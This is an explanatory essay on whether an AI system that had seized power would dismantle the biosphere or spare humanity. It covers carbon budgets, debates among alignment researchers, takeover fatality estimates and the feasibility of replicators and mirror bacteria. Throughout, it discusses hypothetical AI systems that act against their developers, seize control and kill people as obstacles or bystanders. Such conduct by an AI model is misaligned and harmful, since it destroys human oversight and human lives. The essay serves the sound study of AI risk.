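| Where the carbon is | Amount of carbon (kg) | Compared with living things |
|---|---|---|
| Living things | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Air | 5.2 × 10¹⁴ | About half |
| Petroleum | 1–3 × 10¹⁴ | A tenth to a quarter |
| Coal | 1–2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 to 18 times |
| Methane under the sea floor | 1–2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 to 18 times |
| Carbon dioxide dissolved in the sea | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 35 times |
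| Carbonates in rock | About 10¹⁹ | 9,000 times |

Living things hold about a hundredth of one per cent of the total carbon, and less than two per cent of the carbon outside rock. Freitas's figure for rock includes the crust down to about 50 km, far deeper than any mine. But if that carbon is spread evenly, the top kilometre alone holds nearly two hundred times as much as all living things.

The energy in a carbon source and how easy it is to reach matter as well as its size. The carbon in carbonates and carbon dioxide has already combined with oxygen, so a system would have to use energy to extract it. Wood, coal, oil and methane still contain energy as well as carbon. Coal and methane are more plentiful than wood, but they lie under rock or the sea floor, while forests are on the surface. Freitas describes living things as "environmental carbon accumulators", because plants have already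 collected carbon from air that contains very little of it. This advantage belongs mainly to plants. Freitas estimates that bacteria may make up nearly half of all living matter, mostly in soil and in sediments and rock down to about 3 km.

Freitas estimates that an average square metre of land holds about 10 kg of living matter, with about 10⁷ joules of recoverable energy per kilogram, or 10⁸ joules in total. Visible sunlight delivers at most about 10⁷ joules to a square metre on a cloudless day, so the living matter holds roughly as much energy as ten days of sunlight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use these two figures to argue that a system would find the biosphere worth taking apart.

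By these figures, the plants would also soon stop mattering as fuel, since their stored energy can be used only once. Solar panels covering the same ground and capturing a fifth of the light would collect as much energy as the forest held in about fifty clear days, and several times as much in a year. Clouds and winter would slow this, but after the first year or so the ground would be worth much more to the system than the plants had been.

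Living matter might not supply enough energy for its own conversion into machinery. Freitas adopts an estimate by Drexler that ordinary molecular manufacturing would give off about 100 million joules of heat per kilogram of product. A kilogram of living matter contains 0.23 kg of carbon, so turning all of that carbon into machinery would take at least 23 million joules. The same kilogram supplies about 10 million joules, or 19 million if it is as rich in energy as wood. A system with no other source of power would therefore have to burn more than half of what it harvested to build with the rest. Sunlight or a much more efficient process would change this, but a system that ran on sunlight would also have less need for living matter as fuel.

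Whether a system would gain from dismantling the biosphere also depends on what it builds with. A system that built mainly with silicon or aluminium would do better to mine the Earth's crust. Silicon makes up 28 per cent of the crust but only 0.03 per cent of the human body, and some of the classic diamondoid parts that Freitas examined are more than half silicon by weight. Aluminium, which sapphire machines would require, makes up more than 8 per cent of the crust and is almost absent from the body.

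### Ore, obstacle or casualty

A system might destroy living things to use the material they are made of, to clear the land they occupy, or as a side effect of other activities they could not survive. The amount and location of the destruction would depend on the reason.

Living matter is most attractive as ore to a system in a hurry with little equipment. Forests could supply carbon and fuel before the system had opened a mine or built a power station. It would have little reason to harvest the sea, which holds only 0.02 per cent of living matter, according to Freitas. A patient system might not clear the forests. The world's plants produce about 5 × 10¹⁴ kg of new living matter each year, around a tenth of the total stock, so ten years of harvesting could yield as much as a single clearance and leave the plants growing. Freitas estimates that replicators would have to remove between 0.4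 and 10 per cent of living matter a year to outpace its regrowth. A system that wanted only ore would strip the land bare if it valued speed highly, as Omohundro thinks it would, or if it expected to have no use for plants later.

A capable system might clear land to use the ground rather than the material in the plants. By Freitas's figures, photosynthesis captures less than a tenth of one per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Solar panels capture far more, so a system that ran on sunlight could get much more energy from a meadow by covering it with panels. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, might use up the Earth to build supercomputers. Such a system would destroy most things only because they were in the way, and it could clear the ground with fire and bulldozers,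 without a machine that digests leaves. It might begin with deserts, which have plenty of sun and little to remove, and reach the forests only as its demand for land grew.

In the last case, the system kills living things without using or removing them. Freitas considers airborne replicators that run on sunlight and build copies of themselves from gases in the air. They would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which Freitas thinks would be very difficult but possible in theory. A worldwide layer of them could block the sunlight that plants need. They would also take carbon from the air, which holds only about half as much carbon as living things do. Waste heat from very large-scale industry could kill in a similar way. Strictly speaking, this is not disassembly, because the organisms are not taken apart, but they would still die because of the system's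 plan.

An easier source of carbon would remove the reason to mine a forest, but the system might still clear the forest for solar panels. Building its factories underground would leave the land free but could still overheat the surface. Protecting living things from mining, land clearing and heat would require the system to give some weight to their survival or to lose something by destroying them. Sparing them might require it to give up little.

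### Factories, roads and power stations

Industrial systems are also made of useful material, and some of it is much easier to process than a leaf. Freitas pointed to the rubber in tyres and the tar that binds asphalt. Both are rich in energy and uniform in composition, so machines that fed on either would need to process only one kind of material, and traffic would spread them from road to road. Freitas thought the highest near-term danger might come from relatively simple replicators of this sort. However, the world's road asphalt amounts to only about 3 × 10¹³ kg, or 0.6 per cent of the mass of living things, and its tyres to a few thousandths of one per cent.

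Metal is probably the better target. People have already found, mined and smelted the steel in bridges and the copper in cables, so a system that took them would avoid most of that work. Industrial sites may also be in the way, since they tend to occupy level ground near water, roads and power lines. They can also be damaged as a side effect, because dust that shades leaves would also shade solar panels, and power stations and computers need cooling.

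A working machine can be worth far more than its metal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares count technology among the resources in their model because some actions are available only to an agent that has the right machines. If the agent scraps a power station, it gains some steel and copper but loses years of electricity. The plan is not a "cheap lunch" because it does not return the resources it used. An early system would depend on existing power stations and chip factories, and on the people who run them, so it would have a strong reason to keep them working. Those people need food, so it would also have a reason to keep at least some farmland.

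This protection lasts only while replacements are slow to build. Drexler calculated that an advanced molecular manufacturing system could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. A system with machinery a thousand times slower could still double its productive capacity every twelve days. An old power station would then be useful mostly for its metal and land.

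## Why it might leave people or the biosphere alone

A system with no interest in living things would take them apart whenever doing so brought even a slight net gain. But if it would gain very little by killing people or clearing forests, a very weak reason to spare them might stop it. Researchers disagree over whether a system that had seized power would have even a weak reason, and whether that reason would lead it to preserve anything people would recognise as survival.

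Most of the argument is in blog posts and their comments, and it is mainly about people. Forests and oceans are mentioned as part of what keeps people alive. This section considers people and the biosphere separately because people could outlive the biosphere. Saying that a system "cares" about something means only that its goals give that thing some weight, so the system would give up some resources for it.

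### How much a system gains by killing

Nate Soares, who had helped prove the theorems about indifferent agents, makes the case for destruction in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He repeats the point that more plentiful energy elsewhere would not protect people from a system completely indifferent to them. Such a system could kill life on Earth without touching it, by enclosing the Sun in solar collectors and letting the planet freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another, which could become a rival. Soares thinks that taking people apart would be easier than watching all of them indefinitely.

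Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the technique of training AI models from human feedback, replied that Soares should estimate how much an AI would gain by killing people. Christiano guessed that it would get between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. Sparing people would mainly delay the AI, because it would have to keep Earth livable as it developed. The universe is expanding, so distant galaxies keep passing out of reach, and a delayed AI would reach fewer of them. Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. As a rough check, the universe expands on a timescale of about fourteen billion years, and a month is about 6 × 10⁻¹² of that, which is within his range.

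By this accounting, the biosphere hardly matters as fuel. Burning it would speed the system up slightly, but Christiano calls the benefit "a rounding error" compared with the time lost by keeping Earth habitable. He finds it much more plausible that rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate, killing living things as a side effect rather than to use them as material. He also sees little danger from a human-built rival, because he thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could make serious trouble from humans extremely unlikely using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

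Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that a superintelligence able to spare Earth with little loss would still have to want to do so. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so a system that enclosed the Sun would lose that share of the light by leaving a gap for us. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send someone $77, but he does not send it to everyone who would like it.

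This doesn't refute Christiano's argument, because he never claimed that a system would spare humans just because doing so takes few resources. He claims that when the gain from not sparing them is so small, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh it, so the argument should be about whether the system has such a preference. He estimates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People would readily spend more than that on protecting the environment, or even on treating fictional characters well.

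People might also try to make themselves worth keeping by producing things a superintelligence wants. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) starts from a model in which people can punish a superintelligence, then weakens their position step by step. First the system becomes too strong to punish but has to compete with rivals for what people produce. Then it has no rivals, and in the bleakest case it has no long-term stake in humanity. The paper argues that misalignment and a vast gap in strength "are not enough to guarantee catastrophe".

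Trade of this kind requires people to produce something the system wants and cannot get elsewhere using fewer resources. Under the law of comparative advantage, a country that is worse at making everything can still gain from trade, but Yudkowsky points out that the law assumes both parties will continue to exist. After cars came into use, some horses were worth less than the hay they ate. Trade therefore protects people only until the system's own machinery can replace them, which is also when that machinery would become a serious threat to the biosphere.

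### Shelters, uploads and the whole Earth

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt assumes that AI systems have already seized effectively all power, and that they act flagrantly against their developers' intentions and no other human group controls them. If these systems had no reason to keep people alive, he expects that everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion that might boil the oceans, take the biosphere apart for energy and material, or dismantle the planet. The systems might also kill people who were mildly in the way.

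Keeping people alive during the expansion would probably slow it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Greenblatt estimates that the systems would give up well below a billionth of the resources they would eventually reach.

Sparing people would take few resources, partly because they need very little energy. Yudkowsky calculates that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts. The sunlight reaching Earth carries roughly 200,000 times as much. Growing food under cover would take much more energy than the food contains, but still only a small part of what Earth receives. A system could expand at full speed until it could build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then resume expanding outside.

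Greenblatt also considers uploading, which means scanning a person's brain and running a digital copy of them on a computer. He counts it as death unless the person would accept it on reflection.

| What the system spares | Rough price, as a share of its eventual resources | What could happen to the biosphere |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, without catastrophic damage | Probably less than a billionth | It largely survives |
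| People in shelters | Less than sparing Earth | It could disappear |
| People as uploads only | Perhaps a trillionth, or less | It could disappear |

These differences matter more for the biosphere than for people. A system that cared only about keeping humans alive would have no reason to preserve Earth, even though doing so would take only a small share of its resources. It would choose the arrangement that used the fewest resources, which might mean keeping people in shelters while the oceans boiled. It would spare the biosphere only if it gave some weight to living things themselves or to what people want, since most people would presumably rather not spend their lives in a shelter.

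### When a little care is too little

A system loses little by sparing people or the biosphere only if it can wait for resources. Greenblatt thinks slight care could fail if a month's delay made the system lose much more than a millionth of what it values. Suppose the system values resources one per cent less for every year it has to wait for them. In a month's delay it would lose about 0.08 per cent of their value, nearly a million times the billionth that a perfectly patient system might lose. To keep the monthly loss below a millionth, the system would have to discount the future by no more than about a thousandth of one per cent a year.

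This does not show that real systems would be too impatient, because a system whose goal concerned only the final state of the universe might not discount the future at all. Impatience would also make a takeover less likely because, as Greenblatt points out, an impatient system has less to gain from power that arrives late and more reason to accept a deal with people now.

Competition can make even patient systems hurry. Suppose two systems start level and the industry of each doubles every twelve days. If one pauses for thirty days to build shelters, the other ends up nearly six times as large. If industry doubles only once a year, the same pause puts the rival just six per cent ahead. A competing system could therefore lose most of its share, or a war, through a month's delay that would reduce a lone system's eventual resources by less than a billionth. Christiano thought in 2023 that conflict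 between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A race would also make forests more attractive as raw material, because even a small lead would be so valuable.

Competing systems could avoid this if they all agreed to pause, since each would then lose very little by waiting. Greenblatt therefore considers a race dangerous only if the systems cannot coordinate. But if even some of them want to expand quickly, they will do so unless the others make an agreement with them or fight them. Soares expects less trouble from drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single system could gain a decisive advantage fairly easily.

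Competition between systems could also weaken their concern for people over a longer period. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that, in general, systems that do not put gathering power first are likely to lose influence to those that do. The discussion headed *Shouldn't we expect that ultimately the only thing selected for is mostly caring about long run power?* adds the qualification that a system can compete either by wanting power for its own sake or by wanting something else and planning well enough to gather power first. A far-sighted system could therefore win the race with its concern for people intact, but people would still need somewhere habitable to live during the race.

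A system might also care slightly about people or the biosphere but never act on it. Greenblatt observes that human organisations almost never do a good job of very small tasks that need very few resources and are unrelated to their main work, because every task takes attention and planning, however small it is. He thinks such neglect is plausible but unlikely in AI systems, which might handle these tasks better in the middle of a massive expansion.

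It is also difficult to say what "a little" means. In a reply beneath Greenblatt's notes, a reader imagines a system that loses 1 point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it can use for its own purposes. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people, so it would give up eight million stars to avoid doing so. That sounds generous, and the reader concludes that such a system would slow its expansion to keep people alive.

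Greenblatt's estimates of the resources required suggest that the system might not leave people or the biosphere alone. If a billion galaxies are within reach and each has a hundred billion stars, the system could reach 10²⁰ stars. His rough estimate for uploads is a trillionth of that, or a hundred million stars, which is more than twelve times what the system would give up. His upper estimate for Earth is a billionth, or an entire galaxy. The system would have to value each person at about twelve stars to give up that much.

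Greenblatt's argument is much stronger if the system devotes a fixed share of its resources to people, such as a billionth, because the amount they receive then grows with the total. If the system instead places a fixed value on people and weighs it against everything else it could have, a larger universe makes it less likely to spare them, because a month's delay for their sake would lose it more stars.

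### What it would care about

Soares thinks it moderately likely that a system would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he argues that this might not keep any actual humans alive, because the system might prefer to replace us with an improved imitation, which he counts as killing us.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, develops the objection by arguing that preferences affect one another. Many people want to preserve nature, but with enough power they might remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat their hosts alive. A system that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise change it to suit its other preferences.

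Even a benign preference such as "free people getting what they want" can be read in many ways. The system could grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity's destruction. It could govern people forever by the values of the 2020s. Or it could count all forms of life nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. Still, the nematode example shows that a system could save a good deal of life on Earth without doing much for people.

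Christiano replied to an earlier version of this argument in the comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). He argued that if people tried to help weaker creatures and the creatures hated the proposed help, most people would try something else. Respecting others' wishes in practice, he said, involves ideas such as autonomy and does not require a perfect theory of what is good for them. Another commenter added that anyone afraid of ruining an alien species could leave it alone.

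Christiano's argument is the stronger one on bare survival. There are many ways to help people badly, but leaving them alone is a fairly simple instruction, and a forest left alone needs only its sunlight, water and climate. But of Greenblatt's three options, leaving Earth alone would require a system to give up the most, and it would choose that option only if it cared about more than keeping people alive.

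Others in that discussion with Soares disagreed about whether concern for existing creatures would last. One participant expected that a system which thought about its values for long enough would stop favouring beings that merely happened to exist over better ones it could create. Christiano doubted that humans would reason their way to that conclusion. Another participant would spend a large part of their money to end factory farming, but would not mind a future without chickens. Such concern is a reason to prevent animal suffering, but not to preserve a species, let alone an ecosystem.

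The system might also spare people because somebody else would reward it for doing so. It might meet, or expect to meet, aliens who value human survival. Christiano mentions the stranger possibility that humans who kept control elsewhere might simulate AI systems that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that behave kindly. A system that could not rule out being in such a simulation would have a reason to be kind. This is a form of "acausal trade", in which parties who cannot communicate each act on what they expect the other to do. Greenblatt thinks that only a tiny fraction of such parties would need to care, though the AI would have to take the reasoning seriously. Soares calls at least one version of it "mumbojumbo", but accepts that a system might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. If the aliens accepted stored minds, the system would have no reason to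 preserve living bodies or ecosystems for them.

### What the estimates are worth

Greenblatt turned these considerations into numbers for three routes to mass death. All of them assume that an AI takeover has happened.

| Route | How people die | Estimated deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | The growing machine economy destroys what people need, or kills those in its way | A 25% chance that a large fraction die, and about 30% of people in expectation | 15% |
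| The takeover itself | Killing helps the systems to gain or keep power, or failed attempts kill people along the way | About 25% of people in expectation, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5%, on the same condition |
| An active wish | The systems want people dead, or want to alter them beyond recognition | An 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |

Combining the routes, Greenblatt estimates that about 50 per cent of people would die in expectation, meaning the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. He also estimates about a 25 per cent chance of extinction, which he defines as the takeover causing the death of every human within 300 years.

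The estimate for industrial expansion depends mostly on two guesses. One is an 85 per cent chance that the systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and the other is an 80 per cent chance that a small motive would be enough. Multiplying these gives about 70 per cent, which leaves about a 30 per cent chance of disaster. The final estimate is 25 per cent, because the systems might have a much stronger motive or might not want to expand quickly.

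The reader who proposed the example with the stars accepts the structure of this argument but thinks the chance of even slight care is at most 10 to 15 per cent. Replacing Greenblatt's 85 per cent with 12.5, while keeping his other guess, raises the estimated chance of disaster from about 30 per cent to 90. Neither has a measurement that could settle the matter.

These probabilities are personal judgements. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. In a reply to Soares's 2023 post, he gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and later revised this to 20 per cent. Christiano, who in 2023 gave about a 50 per cent chance of billions of deaths after a takeover, still thinks that many people would be reasonably likely to die. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin,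 2026), he explains that nobody can derive even the probability of a takeover from a quantitative model or a set of comparable events, so any figure expresses "someone's subjective opinion".

None of these figures estimates the likelihood of deliberate disassembly. Greenblatt's 15 per cent covers every way industrial expansion could cause human extinction, and taking the biosphere apart is only one of them. The likelihood of disassembly could also be higher than 15 per cent, because the biosphere could be destroyed while people survived in shelters or as uploads.

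Another objection to Greenblatt's estimates is that they leave considerable room for outcomes in which a large fraction of people die and the rest live, whereas one might expect either few deaths or nearly total ones. People who saw the oceans begin to boil would fight. If they defeated the system early, most would live, but if they were losing and still dangerous, the system would have a reason to kill the rest. Armies, hospitals and power grids also tend to hold deaths down until they fail, and then deaths rise very quickly. For billions to die as bystanders while billions more survived, the system would have to disarm humanity almost at once, care enough to do so without killing everyone, and yet not care enough to prevent the bystanders' deaths.

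This is a good reason to doubt the middle outcomes, but it does not make extermination the only alternative to a human victory. A system that had won outright could confine people instead of killing them. One commenter on Soares's post argues that several superintelligent guards for every human would take few resources compared with keeping the human alive. Greenblatt notes that killing fewer people might help a system keep human allies for a while. The premise that there would be a destructive conflict is also open to dispute. In a reply to the philosopher Herman Cappelen and colleagues, Svarc, of Arb Research, argues that they have not substantiated their claim that extremely powerful AI systems would enter such a conflict with humanity.

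Damage to the biosphere need not be either slight or near total, because forests and plankton do not organise a resistance that a system would have to crush. People would still have strong reasons to defend the land that feeds them, so a system that wanted the forests early might have to defeat people first. If it waited until it had defeated them, it could take as much or as little of the biosphere as it liked.

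## Whether such machinery could be built on purpose

A machine system with the goal of taking the biosphere apart would need machinery able to do it. It could try to build replicators from materials unlike those of living things, such as diamondoid, or it could alter living cells. Nobody has yet built even one working part of a diamondoid machine atom by atom. Living cells already replicate, but it is doubtful whether anyone could get them to build what such a system would be trying to produce, such as computers.

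### From a leaf to a diamondoid part

A diamondoid machine that fed on a forest would have to refine leaves into feedstock itself or rely on a companion machine to do so. Whichever machine did the refining would have to break up the large carbon-bearing molecules, remove most of the oxygen and the minerals, and turn the rest into one or two pure compounds.

Building with those compounds is harder still. Adding carbon to diamond at low temperature requires fragments that would react with almost anything else they touched. Each fragment must stay capped until it is near its destination, and the tool carrying it must release it at the right moment. Freitas's estimate of a replicator's mass implies that a carbon machine one thousandth of a millimetre across would contain about 150 billion atoms. It would have to make about 75 million placements a second to copy itself in 1,000 seconds, if it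 placed two atoms at a time.

Industry already turns wood into simple gases by heating it, but a microscopic machine could not, because heat escapes from a tiny chamber almost at once. It would have to digest the leaf at ordinary temperatures, as fungi do with enzymes. Large digesters that supplied separate builders would avoid this heat loss.

### The argument that bacteria are already close to the best design

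Critics of microscopic replicators argue that any version able to survive outdoors would end up much like a bacterium. Part of their argument is that a machine digesting a leaf has to speed up some reactions and not others. Enzymes do this by binding to a particular molecule and changing shape, which requires some weak bonds. Weak bonds break when heated, and although some microbes grow at 100 °C, critics think none could at 200 °C. Even at room temperature, an enzyme shakes too violently for a rigid arm holding it to place atoms precisely. A replicator that needs enzymes also needs something like a ribosome to make them. Most of the machine would then be a cell, and the critics see little use for adding an arm.

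Metals would be no easier to build with. Most metal surfaces oxidize in air or water, so a machine that added aluminium one atom at a time would end up with aluminium oxide all the way through. Very small metal parts also corrode quickly. The supply of metal would be another limit, since a shortage of iron, one of the more common elements, already limits the growth of algae and bacteria in many places.

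The critics also think a replicator needs a liquid interior, because surfaces stick together strongly at this scale and water keeps the parts of a cell moving. But the fragments that build diamond would react with water, so diamond has to be built in a vacuum. A cell-sized machine would have to bring in wet food without letting the vacuum leak. No one knows how to remove carbon from diamond at low temperature either, so it is hard to see how a replicator in a diamond shell could grow and divide as bacteria do.

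Drexler's defenders reply that a tool holding a fragment in an exact position needs no selective catalyst, because the position determines which reaction happens. This is a fair answer for building, but not for digestion, where the incoming molecules can't be predicted. Stickiness matters less if the parts are attached to a frame. A replicator could also build its copy outside its own shell, as a factory would, instead of dividing. The vacuum problem depends on size, since laboratories maintain excellent vacuums in steel chambers and a nanofactory could presumably do the same. The objections are much stronger against a free-living diamondoid microbe than against a fixed factory with a separate digester.

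There is less support for the broader claim that evolution has left no useful designs undiscovered. The physicist Jeremy England calculated that the bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than six times the minimum heat that physics allows for a cell that grows as it does, so a competitor could not use vastly less energy per copy. But the calculation does not cover strength, or abilities that evolution never selected for in microbes, such as making computer chips.

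### Attempts to build with diamond

The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley thought that even building such a machine was impossible. In a published debate with Drexler in 2003, he argued that it would need too many "fat fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that its "sticky fingers" could not let go of them. Drexler replied that his tools would position fragments already bonded to them, so they would not need a finger on each atom.

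The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group that Freitas and Merkle led from the early 2000s, planned to demonstrate mechanical assembly, make it programmable and run many tools in parallel by 2023, and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Nearly all of its published work was computational. One study simulated a tool made from small carbon cages in which two germanium atoms hold a pair of carbon atoms. Pressing the carbon onto a diamond surface was easy, but pulling the tool away took about 5 electronvolts (a unit suited to single bonds), and the carbon would have reached a lower energy by leaving with the tool. This was the "sticky fingers" problem that Smalley had raised. The tool left its carbon on the surface in one simulated attempt out of five. In a later, more elaborate simulation, it succeeded every time.

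Only one experimental team took part, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. It gave up on diamond after ten months. Atoms on a diamond surface are extremely difficult to image, so the team could not have told whether a placement had worked. It moved to silicon and learned to flip a pair of surface atoms between two tilted positions by pulling on one of them. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the group's work, reports that in hundreds of attempts the group never flipped a pair in its natural arrangement without affecting a neighbour.

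By 2023 almost no one seemed to be working on the mechanical assembly of diamond. A sceptical review that year included a guess that molecular nanotechnology was at least sixty years away at the existing pace of progress, if it was possible at all.

### Eighteen carbon atoms on silicon

That assessment now looks too pessimistic about the first step, though not necessarily about the rest. In work co-authored by Freitas and Merkle, the Ottawa company CBN Nano Technologies has since shown that a designed molecule can add or remove chosen atoms by mechanical contact.

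The company's method reverses a scanning tunnelling microscope. In the ordinary instrument, a sharp metal tip moves over a surface, and the tiny current between them is used to image the surface's atoms. The shape of the tip's end is usually unknown and can change during the work. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) introduced a version with a flat silicon chip in place of the tip and tall molecules scattered on the surface beneath. An upright molecule acts as the tip, images the chip, and can then react with it. According to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article in a cryonics newsletter, the first experiments removed a chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

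Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the method to add carbon. Their tool is a three-legged molecular cage with a germanium atom that carries two carbon atoms and an iodine cap. Working in a vacuum at 4 K (about −269 °C), the operators remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip to prepare a site, remove the iodine with a voltage, and align the tool with the site. Then they set the voltage to zero and repeatedly move the chip towards the tool, going slightly further each time and taking a new image after each approach. When the carbon touches the site, it bonds to the silicon. As the chip retreats, the bond to the germanium breaks and both carbon atoms stay on the silicon.

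Cowie and colleagues placed nine carbon pairs in an X, 18 atoms in all. They also added new pairs to pairs already on the chip, which produced chains of four carbon atoms. One sequence built two such chains side by side:

| Step | Successful attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place the first pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
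| Extend the other pair to four atoms | 27 of 32 | 84% |

If the steps fail independently, all four succeed about 70 per cent of the time. At 93 per cent per step, a hundred steps would all succeed only about once in 1,400 attempts. Drexler's minimal assembler could tolerate an error rate of one in a hundred million, so the rate would have to fall several million-fold unless the machinery could find and repair most of its mistakes.

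Early results suggest that better tools and repair could both help. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the original tool on bare silicon, where it deposited carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then made a tool for removing silicon, with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the germanium. It removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, roughly the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent even after 100 successes, but this is a large improvement for such a small redesign. When one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, the team could remove it with a second.

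These experiments largely answer Smalley's objection in principle, since a tool did hold a fragment, position it and release it. They are still far from a replicator. The carbon was placed on silicon, which avoids the difficulty of imaging diamond. Chemists had made every tool beforehand, and each was spent after delivering one pair of atoms. Biostasis has an interest in the technology, because cryonicists hope that molecular machines will one day repair frozen bodies, but it acknowledges that the experiments do not amount to an assembler.

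Alonso Perez and colleagues, who work outside the company, are more cautious about how easy such work is. When they deposited single copper atoms from a metal tip, reliable consecutive placements were "the exception rather than the norm", although they note that another group did it consistently over hundreds of events. They argue that anything resembling Drexler's factory would also need an autonomous system to recognise what the microscope has imaged and decide what to do next. A one-micron replicator would contain about eight billion times as many atoms as the carbon X.

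### Starting with a cell that already works

Yudkowsky has a reply to the chemical objections that does not depend on diamond. He points out that algae are already microscopic, solar-powered factories that copy themselves, and says a superintelligence could repurpose them. He is discussing what an AI would need in order to kill the people who maintain its computers and keep running without them. He suggests that repurposed algae could build enough computing hardware for this.

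Algae are free-living replicators that run on sunlight, so the problems of catalysis and a liquid interior have at least one solution. They do not show that a cell could make a computer. They are also a poor model for disassembly, because they take their carbon from carbon dioxide rather than from other organisms. Fungi and bacteria do break down forests, but slowly, because cellulose and lignin are hard to digest. Two participants in the online debate have estimated how fast altered organisms could act, neither using a model. One thinks they might take centuries to cover the planet. The other expects that an organism without natural enemies could destroy important ecosystems within years if somebody released it in many places.

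*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, an online essay, extends the argument from biology with a series of fallbacks. It first argues that so many machines are possible that a proof ruling them all out would have to be extremely robust, and that most apparent obstacles probably have a way round them. Even if biology is the best that microscopic machinery can do, people are biological machines and they build power stations. A designer could create a social species, somewhat like ants, that hatches with plans for a nuclear power plant and a chip factory in its DNA. If that is too hard, the essay falls back on a robotic factory that copies itself, which requires no new chemistry.

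The first step shifts the burden of proof to skeptics. Nobody can rule out every design, but that does not show that any particular design works, or that a system could find one that does. The second step is better because it has an existence proof, but that proof is more limited than it looks. No single person can build a power station, but industrial society can, with its billions of members, huge stock of existing tools and long history of trial and error.

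The essay also notes that a gram of DNA can store about 215 petabytes, but a bacterium carries far less than a gram. Its genome is typically a few million letters long, or about a megabyte, and the human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte. A larger genome could hold more plans, but storing the plans for a chip factory is a small part of being able to build one.

In a reply to the essay, a reader proposed a more practical version. Some small animals multiply within days, so a system might grow large numbers of "biorobots" from air, power and simple feed, and steer them from ordinary computers. The animals would not need to think or carry plans. Others objected that fruit flies are far from being useful workers, and that merging millions of them into larger machines would produce a lot of waste heat. The reader conceded that feasibility in principle does not mean anyone will build the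 system, and that early AI systems might not be capable enough to design it with the computers available at the time.

Another disadvantage of biology is that living cells tolerate copying errors that a designer could make fatal to a diamondoid machine. If a self-directed system released billions of altered cells, selection would favor the ones that copied fastest, whether or not they still did what the system's plan required. Altered biology therefore looks easier for such a system to start than diamondoid machinery, but harder to control.

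### Mirror bacteria

The best-studied replicator that could exist only by design is a bacterium made of mirror-image molecules. Many biological molecules come in two forms that differ like a left and a right hand. Life almost exclusively uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

Evolution is very unlikely to produce a fully mirror-image cell, because an ordinary cell with only a few mirror-image parts would usually malfunction. But there is good reason to expect a fully mirror-image cell to work, since the laws that govern chemistry are almost identical for a molecule and its mirror image. The obstacle is making a complete set of parts and getting them to start working together as a living cell.

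*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, December 2024) warned against trying to build mirror organisms. Its 38 authors included two Nobel laureates, and some had spent years working towards the technology. Two of the 38 later wrote in Think Global Health that such organisms could be possible within 10 to 30 years. The J. Craig Venter Institute's announcement of the paper, *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024), put the capability at least a decade away.

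The main concern is that mirror bacteria might resist many immune defences. Immune molecules recognise and attack an invader partly by its shape, and a mirror-image molecule may not fit them. The same mismatch could protect mirror bacteria in the wild from predators and viruses adapted to ordinary cells. According to McCarty and Moorhouse's summary in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the 300-page technical report published with the warning describes how mirror organisms could spread quickly across the world, cause fatal infections in people and drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction.

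McCarty and Moorhouse also call the risks uncertain. The most obvious doubt is whether a mirror bacterium could feed itself well, since its enzymes should have trouble with ordinary food just as ordinary enzymes have trouble with mirror molecules. Most of the protein and sugar in a forest would have the wrong handedness, so the bacterium would have to live mainly on simple molecules that have no handedness. That might slow its growth a great deal in some places and very little in others. This is difficult to test without making the organism that McCarty and Moorhouse want nobody to make.

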